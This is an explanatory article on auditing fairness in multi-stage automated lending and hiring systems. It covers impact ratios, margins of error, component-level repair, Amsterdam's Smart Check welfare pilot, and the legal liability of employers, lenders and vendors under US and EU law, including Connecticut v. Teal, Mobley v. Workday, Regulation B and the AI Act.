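The auditor starts by choosing the outcome that matters to applicants. Some approved applicants may be offered such a high interest rate that they turn the loan down. If this happens more often in one group, the auditor should count the loans people took rather than approvals.

The auditor then needs a list of everyone who tried to get a loan. The lender's database probably contains only completed applications, but the website's logs may record who gave up halfway. Suppose 1,000 people from each group start the form, 900 from group A and 700 from group B finish it, and the lender approves half of the finishers in each group. The impact ratio is 1 among people who finished the form but 0.78 among people who started it. People who were too discouraged to start leave no record. To estimate their number, the auditor has to compare the applicants with an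 outside population, such as local adults with similar incomes.

The choice of measure depends partly on the available data, because a lender rarely knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. The auditor should choose the measure before looking at the results, because a lender that can pick from several measures afterwards will often find one it passes.

Every gap also needs a margin of error. For two approval rates, p(A) and p(B), among n(A) and n(B) applicants, an approximate 95% range is

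p(A) − p(B) ± 1.96 × √[p(A)(1 − p(A)) / n(A) + p(B)(1 − p(B)) / n(B)]

If the lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the gap is ten percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. With 50 in each, it runs from about 29 points against group B to 9 points in its favour, so the auditor can't tell which group is worse off.

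Even a precise result for each group can hide a problem. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of men and women in each group and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| **Everyone** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

The lender passes a fairness test by group and another by sex, yet women in group A and men in group B fare badly. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Kearns and three co-authors named this "fairness gerrymandering", after drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They proposed defining a large collection of subgroups in advance and searching it for the largest disparity, with each disparity weighted by the subgroup's size. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, though in practice an ordinary learning algorithm can often do it.

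Weighting subgroups by size keeps a handful of unlucky applicants from dominating the results, but it gives little weight to a small subgroup that the lender treats very badly. Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level will find about five disparities even if the lender treats everyone fairly. The auditor can guard against this by searching half of the records and checking any disparities against the other half.

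### Tracing the gap to a component

Suppose the audit finds that the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The lender now needs to know which of its three checks to repair first. Wang and colleagues, who studied fairness in systems that multiply several scores, developed counterfactual testing to answer this question. Without retraining any model, the auditor replaces one check's stored scores with a repaired version, leaves the others unchanged and recalculates the system's gap between the groups. The auditor repeats this for each check, then ranks the checks by how much the gap shrank.

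The lender's checks give only a pass or a fail, so a simulated repair lets through the people in group B who came closest to passing, until the two groups pass that check at the same rate. These are the results for 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Group B's approval rate if the lender repairs only this check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 90% | 70% | 33% | 27 points |
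| Credit model | 70% | 50% | 45% | 15 points |
| Affordability check | 80% | 70% | 34% | 26 points |
| **All three** | | | **56%** | **4 points** |

The identity check and the credit model have equal gaps when measured separately, but repairing the credit model gets five times as many additional people from group B through all three checks. Either repair lets another 200 people from group B pass the repaired check. Of those 200, 150 also pass the other two checks if the credit model is repaired, compared with only 30 if the identity check is repaired. A team that looked only at its own component could not know this.

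Wang and colleagues found the same kind of difference in their commercial recommender system. The model that predicted clicks had a gap of 10.2 percentage points, and one of the models that predicted satisfaction had a gap of 10.8. Repairing the click model cut the system's gap from 15.5 points to 9.4, while repairing the satisfaction model cut it only to 12.1. In their test on German credit data, repairing three of the four scores did nearly as much as repairing all four.

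The calculation is more complicated when one component's output feeds into another. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose identity check uses nationality and place of birth, which anti-money-laundering rules justify. The check produces a risk score, and a second model uses that score to set credit limits. A test of the identity check would find a lawful use of nationality, and a list of the credit model's inputs would not include nationality. To simulate a repair to the identity check, the bank would have to rerun the credit model with the new risk scores.

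Simulations also tend to be optimistic, because they assume that a team can repair its component as well as the auditor did in the simulation. They show only where a gap arises, so someone still has to judge whether it is justified. For example, the affordability check may fail more people in group B because they have less money to spare.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to flag benefit applications that needed a closer look. Caseworkers normally did this and passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.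 The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of justified ones.

The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model that staff could inspect, with 15 inputs such as assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted the firm Deloitte and Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission. In its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city lists privacy and human rights assessments, checks by several employees before any final decision, and training to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

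A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the project. The city went ahead despite the council's argument that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone in this way was therefore disproportionate.

It also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the city's first model, where a "sound" application is one that did not need investigation:

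| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the second measure so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations.

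That choice can hide unequal treatment, because a group with fewer sound applications has fewer people whom the model can wrongly flag. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones were sound. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applications in each group, it would have met the city's standard while flagging 26% of the sound Dutch applications and 35% of the sound non-Dutch ones. The difference would be smaller in everyday use, where a much larger share of applications is sound.

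In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

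The city then reweighted its training data, as the Southern European lender did. Past cases that had needed investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the person had a Western one. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to the journalists, Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation.

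According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

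The evidence of bias may be inconclusive. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% higher rate. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who had managed it, would have liked another year of testing, but said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased.

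### What the earlier tests missed

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A cut-off that suits the training data will flag far too many people in ordinary work, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that this had happened. The city could have corrected the excess by raising the cut-off, but the mismatch would not explain why the bias changed direction.

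Nobody has established the reason. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed enough from those in the earlier test that a correction tuned to the earlier group went too far. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. In either case, the city had tested its model on different people and under different conditions from those in the pilot.

The tests also covered too few groups. The city had never compared people with and without children. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people with sound applications, and that reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that the correction might leave women with a migration background no better off.

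A better pilot would have randomly assigned each application to the model or a caseworker, then had investigators check a random sample of applications, whether flagged or not. That would have shown which system was fairer, but it would have needed many more than 1,600 applications.

### Repairing one part or all of them

One option for the lender in the example is to repair all three checks. It would then approve 56% of group B, close to group A's 60%. The teams can work separately, but each needs to know which group each person in its data belongs to. The vendor also has to agree to change its product.

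The method of repair also matters. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues rescaled each group's scores so that both components had an average of zero and the same spread in each group. Repairing only the second component left an exposure gap of 0.15, but repairing both left a gap of 0.39. This is probably because the system multiplies the scores, and a positive score times a negative one is negative. In group B, people who did well on one component tended to do badly on the other, so about three-quarters of that group's products would be negative, compared with half of group A's.

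Repairing only the most influential component takes less work. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a system that answers questions from documents. A retriever finds 30 documents, a reranker picks the best five, and a language model writes the answer. The researchers asked questions for which a named man and a named woman were both correct, and measured how often the system chose only the man or only the woman. It favoured men on some topics, such as actors and filmmakers, and women on others, such as human rights. Across a set of these topics, the disparities cancelled out to an average of almost exactly zero.

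Park and colleagues changed only the reranker. They gave the language model one document at a time, recorded which person it chose, and trained the reranker to prefer documents that supported the sex the system had neglected on that topic. This cut the average size of the disparity by 51% on the dataset they trained on and by 40% on another, with no real loss of accuracy. A single reranker for all topics did worse because it favored the sex that had been neglected on most topics.

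The repair worked because the researchers trained the reranker on the system's final answers. Balancing the documents alone would not have been enough. In the first dataset, the retrieval stage found the woman's article more reliably than the man's on eight of the nine topics, yet the system still favoured the man on four of those eight. But a reranker, like any later stage in a pipeline, can only choose from what it receives.

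A third option is to leave the components alone and adjust the final decision, for example by setting a lower cut-off for group B. This works however the components interact, because it acts on their combined result. But the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and it often doesn't. US law also generally forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race or sex. Nor does the adjustment help the lender tell which members of group B will repay.

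### Searching for an equally accurate model

The lender may be able to avoid these problems by finding a different credit model. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. One model wrongly approves ten people in group A and wrongly refuses ten in group B, so it approves 70 from A and 50 from B. A second model wrongly approves five people and wrongly refuses five in each group, so it approves 60 from both. Each model makes 20 mistakes, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second.

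US lawyers call such an option a less discriminatory alternative. Retraining a model with a different random starting point is often enough to produce one, so a lender can train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the smallest gap. But it could go on doing this forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop. If training another model costs c, and reducing the gap by one unit is worth b, the lender may stop when

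expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b

If each model costs $500 to train and the lender values each percentage point at $10,000, it can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.05 points. The lender can't know this expected reduction exactly, so Hays and colleagues use the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit, which the lender could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, the improvement from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases little improvement was left to find before the tenth.

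A small disparity in old data does not prove that a model is a genuine alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, imagine a rule that approves every new applicant but only the past applicants who repaid. It makes no errors on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it would ruin the lender. They conclude that a court has to ask whether an alternative would work on people outside the existing data, which takes judgement as well as measurement. They also prove that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. In their experiments, though, random retraining sometimes reduced disparities on new data without reducing performance.

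US regulators and courts have not settled how accurate the alternative must be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that they have sometimes asked for one that is "equally effective" and sometimes for one that is "approximately equally effective". Regulated lenders also search for alternatives in very different ways, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending.

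A search of this kind normally measures the gap produced by one model, but applicants are affected by the gap across the whole system. A credit model that passes more people from group B helps very little if most of them then fail the affordability check. Hays and colleagues' rule works for any measure with fixed upper and lower limits, though, so the lender could test each new credit model within its full set of checks and compare final approval rates. Even then, retraining cannot find an alternative that requires different data or a better target variable.

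### Working with incomplete records

All of these methods require knowing which group people belong to. US mortgage lenders have to report loan data that regulators can use to look for discrimination, but for most other loans the rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and errors in these estimates distort the measured gap. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, true approval rates of 60% and 30% will look like 54% and 36%, and a gap of 30 points will shrink to 18. The gap may instead look too large if the method mistakes members of group B for members of group A mainly when they live in wealthy areas, because the people left in group B will be poorer than the group as a whole.

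Ramadan and colleagues point out a similar difficulty in Europe, where EU law requires bias audits of high-risk systems but data protection law mostly prohibits collecting the sensitive data those audits need. One solution is to use records that a trusted body already holds. Algorithm Audit, an organisation that tests software for bias, used data from Statistics Netherlands to study how checks on Dutch student grants treated people with a migration background. It examined each stage separately, from the initial population through the risk profile and manual selection to students' objections, and then the process as a whole.

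Amsterdam could not legally give journalists the records of individual applicants. Instead, the journalists sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them and returned only the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. An employer and a software vendor could do the same. However, outsiders have to trust whoever runs the tests, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

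Vendors often know how their model scored each applicant but can't see who got the loan or the job. Their clients have that information but don't know how the model works. Raman and colleagues would therefore have companies that supply general-purpose models disclose who uses them and study how design choices affect fairness, while the companies that use the models test them on real decisions. Vendors may have little incentive to cooperate, though. Black and colleagues note that companies that sell credit scores fall outside the US fair lending laws that bind their clients. Rejected applicants are in an even weaker position. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways of finding a less discriminatory alternative require access to the model or much of its training data.

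Audit results also go out of date. A vendor may update its software, or a new advert may attract different applicants. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* quotes the researcher Hilde Weerts, who argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. An organisation can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by running a new model alongside the old system without acting on the new model's output. Amsterdam tested a model this way in 2022, and the results still changed when the model went live. An organisation therefore has to repeat its audit after every important change, and at regular intervals in case it misses a change.

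### Why test the components as well

Component tests take much less work than an end-to-end audit and can be done before the system harms anyone, but they can't replace the audit. Many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists before building a model, and ban the red ones. This review can remove an obvious proxy with little effort, though it won't catch every combination of weak ones. The lender in the example could test a new credit model on last year's applications in an afternoon, whereas an end-to-end audit would have to wait until enough new people had applied.

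Component tests also reveal biases that cancel out in the final result, like those in the employer's test and interview. The lender may decide to leave such biases alone, but it needs to know about them before it replaces one of its checks.

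## Who is legally responsible for the system's result

An audit may find that an employer rejects one group far more often than another and trace most of the gap to one tool. A rejected applicant who wants a remedy still has to decide whom to sue and what to challenge. In US employment law, a fair final result does not excuse an unfair component, but someone who challenges the final result usually has to identify the component that caused it.

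### A fair result after an unequal test

The rule about fair final results comes from the US Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had provisionally promoted several Black employees to supervisor in its welfare department. They had to pass a written exam to keep the posts, and four who failed sued. About a month before trial, the state promoted people from among those who had passed, considering past performance, recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority.

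| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| **Promoted** | **11 (22.9%)** | **35 (13.5%)** | **1.70** |

Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense to the lawsuit, because Black candidates had done better than white ones overall. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that the four who failed the exam gained nothing when the state promoted other Black candidates. The Court required the state to show that the exam measured skills related to the job, but did not hold that the exam was unlawful.

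Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the dissenters, replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so an employer should be able to defend itself by showing that it treats the group well overall. The federal guidelines of 1978 had similarly allowed enforcement agencies, in general, to leave individual steps alone if the whole process had no adverse impact.

### A hiring process with three tools

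Suppose an employer uses a résumé screener, a skills test and a ranking model. The test passes 60% of men and 40% of women, but the ranking model then favours women enough that men and women get offers at equal rates. An end-to-end audit would show no gap. Under *Teal*, a woman who failed the test can still challenge it, and the employer would have to justify it.

The reverse problem is harder for applicants. In the earlier pipeline, each of the three stages had an impact ratio of 0.85, but the final ratio was 0.61. Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, requires a person who sues to show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact (US Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995), so evidence about the final result alone is normally not enough.

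The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, so an applicant could still challenge a stage with a ratio of 0.85 if the gap is too large to be chance. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the gap is 7.5 percentage points at the résumé screen, give or take 4.4, and 7.4 points at the skills test, give or take 6.4. At the interview the gap is 7.5 points, but so few people remain that the margin of error is 9.5. An applicant could probably prove a disparity at the first two stages but not at the interview, even though the ratio is about the same at all three.

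Under an exception in the 1991 amendment, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if an applicant can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". If the employer records who passed each stage, both the employer and the applicant will find it hard to argue that the stages are inseparable. The exception fits better if the ranking model combines the screener's score and the test answers into a single number, because nobody can then say which applicants each tool rejected.

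The skills and reasoning tests from an earlier section fall between these cases. Each test passed the two groups at the same rate, but requiring both gave an impact ratio of 0.5. The employer would argue that the tests can be analysed separately and that neither has a disparate impact. An applicant could reply that the requirement to pass both is itself the practice with the disparate impact. The applicant's argument seems better, since the harm comes entirely from that requirement, but it depends on a court accepting the requirement as a practice in its own right.

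After an applicant proves a disparity, the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

*Ricci*, decided in 2009, also limits how an employer can repair a disparity. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin. That ban rules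 out many of the repairs researchers have tested, but an employer can still redesign a test or choose a different model for everyone.

### Suing the vendor

Employers buy many of their tools, and *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the seller can be liable too. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could act as a proxy for race, and a graduation year of 1995, which could act as a proxy for age. These are allegations, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

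Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let much of the second go forward in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent, and liable in its own right, if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in deciding whom to hire. A spreadsheet plays no part in that decision, so the company that sells it is not an agent merely because an employer uses it to filter out older applicants.

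Lin was concerned that exempting vendors would leave a gap in the law. A vendor could deliberately build a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and not tell the employers who use it. Those employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know what the tool was doing, so if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for it.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending one. She also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. Workday had objected that its tools varied from employer to employer, but Lin thought it plausible that the tools shared a component that caused the rejections.

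In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

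At this stage the court applied a low standard, roughly whether the allegations of a common policy were plausible. Workday argued that applicants differed in their qualifications and that employers could switch its AI features off. Lin replied that the shared issue was whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Even if that impact varied between employers, applicants could still bring a claim about the system's overall effect. They didn't have to show that they would have got a job, because being made to compete on unequal terms is an injury in itself.

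In July 2025 Lin added people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product that it acquired later and that used different algorithms. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday has tried several times to narrow the case. It argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not job applicants, a view that two federal appeals courts have accepted in other cases. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends.

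On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that some plaintiffs live outside California, but Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Workday had argued that its liability under that law should depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that Workday is directly responsible for its own part in hiring. She also kept one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment. She dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because they had been added without her permission.

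### Workday's defence

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told HR Dive that the tools look only at job qualifications, that customers control their own hiring, and that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs have not been able to check those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covers Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

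In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring nationwide class actions, which would include people who had not chosen to join. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. Workday says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great majority of the people who joined the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data do not include it.

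Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled the features and nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants fared equally badly at both kinds of employer, that would be good evidence that the features were not the cause. But the plaintiffs' accounts of their own applications can't show how often either kind of employer rejected older and younger people.

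The number of rejections alone is weak evidence for either side. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, fewer than one person in 2,000 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But with so many applicants, many people would still be rejected that often, and an applicant who is a poor match for one job is often a poor match for similar ones.

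The plaintiffs want the court to judge one vendor's component across hundreds of employers, but Workday wants it to judge each employer's whole process separately. It argues that recruiters make the decisions, and that only an examination of each job could show whether the employer had delegated any of them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California raised serious doubts about whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could adequately represent so many people unless they changed their approach or brought in other lawyers.

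A victory over Workday would not release the employers. Lin's 2024 order repeats the established rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. Connecticut has gone further with its law SB 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the law bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

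### Lenders and Regulation B

The main federal law in consumer credit is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that apply it, known as Regulation B, which recognised disparate impact for decades.

In 2026 the CFPB removed that part of the rules. When it proposed the change in November 2025, it reasoned that the Act forbids a lender to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race, sex and other listed characteristics, but doesn't contain the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other civil rights laws. Critics answer that congressional committees endorsed an effects test in reports in the 1970s, and that regulators applied one from then on.

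The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB on October 29, 2026. They are also challenging two other changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which was written for an organisation that represents them. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they advertised or opened branches. The other forbids certain special credit programmes designed to reduce racial and other disparities. The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 advice on setting up such programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

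The rule on discouragement concerns people who never enter the system. The special programmes were one of the few ways a lender could openly consider group membership to repair a disparity. The end of disparate impact liability under Regulation B matters most when each check is well meant but the combined result is unequal, because there may be no discriminatory intent to prove.

A lender that deliberately uses a neutral input as a stand-in for race still breaks federal law. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does cover disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest.

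In September 2026, attorneys general from 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It told businesses that antidiscrimination laws still apply and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute. The guidance creates no new duties, but it warns national lenders that the federal change will not protect them everywhere.

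### For and against disparate impact

The federal position changed between 2024 and 2026. In April 2024 the US Department of Justice and other agencies said that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems as it did to other practices. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's case that year. In 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the usual reading of disparate impact under Title VII was unconstitutional.

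Morenoff (2026), who praises the Office's constitutional analysis, objects that when the Supreme Court first found disparate impact in Title VII, it cited only one provision of the law, in a footnote. Opponents also say the doctrine penalises employers for neutral policies that they apply evenly, and pushes them to watch their racial totals and hire by quota to avoid lawsuits. Hiring by quota would mean treating people differently because of their race, which Title VII also forbids.

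The attorneys general reply that neutral rules can exclude people needlessly, and that looking at effects can expose deliberate but disguised discrimination. They also point out that a disparity alone does not make a practice unlawful, because the organisation may justify it.

The textual argument against disparate impact liability is stronger for credit than for employment. Congress expressly codified disparate impact in Title VII in 1991 but has never done so in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The worry that liability encourages quotas is reasonable, though *Teal* weakens it a little. Under *Teal*, an employer that balances its final numbers can still be liable for an unjustified test, so a quota at the end offers little protection. A nervous employer could still try to balance every stage.

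A law that always required proof of intent would miss most of the failures that arise from combining fair parts. The strongest reason to keep some form of disparate impact liability is that it makes employers examine results that no single team chose.

### New York's audits of single tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly bias audits described earlier, covers the smallest part of the system. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers must also publish a summary of each audit and notify candidates. The independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to calculate impact ratios for several tools together.

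The law may also not cover a process that consists entirely of software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter gives equal weight to scores from three vendors, the employer may not need an audit. An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who may be quite different from its own.

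Few employers appear to comply. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tools.

Mills notes that the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the city has mostly waited for complaints, and rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

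Colorado's 2024 AI law required both developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It also required those businesses to assess the effects of each system every year. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and continued to debate replacing it with a narrower one, so the current statute may differ from the 2024 text.

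### When a credit score is the decision

European courts have faced the same gap that worried Lin. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

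EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. Under the ruling, the agency needs one of the legal grounds that permit automated decisions, and the person is entitled to safeguards such as the chance to contest the result.

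Under the judgment, responsibility depends on how people use a component. The same score might count as a decision at a lender whose staff nearly always follow it, but as only one piece of evidence at a lender whose staff often depart from it. The agency may not know how its customers use the score. The judgment concerns an individual's right to an explanation and a review, and it does not require a score to treat groups equally.

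That requirement comes from the EU's equality laws, which forbid indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact. In *Barber* (1990), the Court of Justice held that men and women must receive equal pay in each element of their pay, not just in total, much as *Teal* applies to each test. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that if a pay system is too opaque to analyse and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An applicant facing several entangled hiring tools could make a similar argument.

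### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility in advance between a system's provider and its deployer. It classifies most AI used to select job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer or lender, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and tell applicants that the system is being used. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

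These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A company should assume that the duties already apply unless it has confirmed that a later date covers its system.

Under the Act, each product is a separate AI system, so an employer with three vendors has three systems and three providers. Each provider must examine its own product, and the employer must monitor all three, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to compare the final outcomes of applicants who pass through all of them. Lenders come closer to having that duty because, before using a high-risk system to assess people's credit, they must describe the process in which they will use it, the groups it is likely to affect and the harm it could do to them. Most private employers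 do not have to make that assessment.
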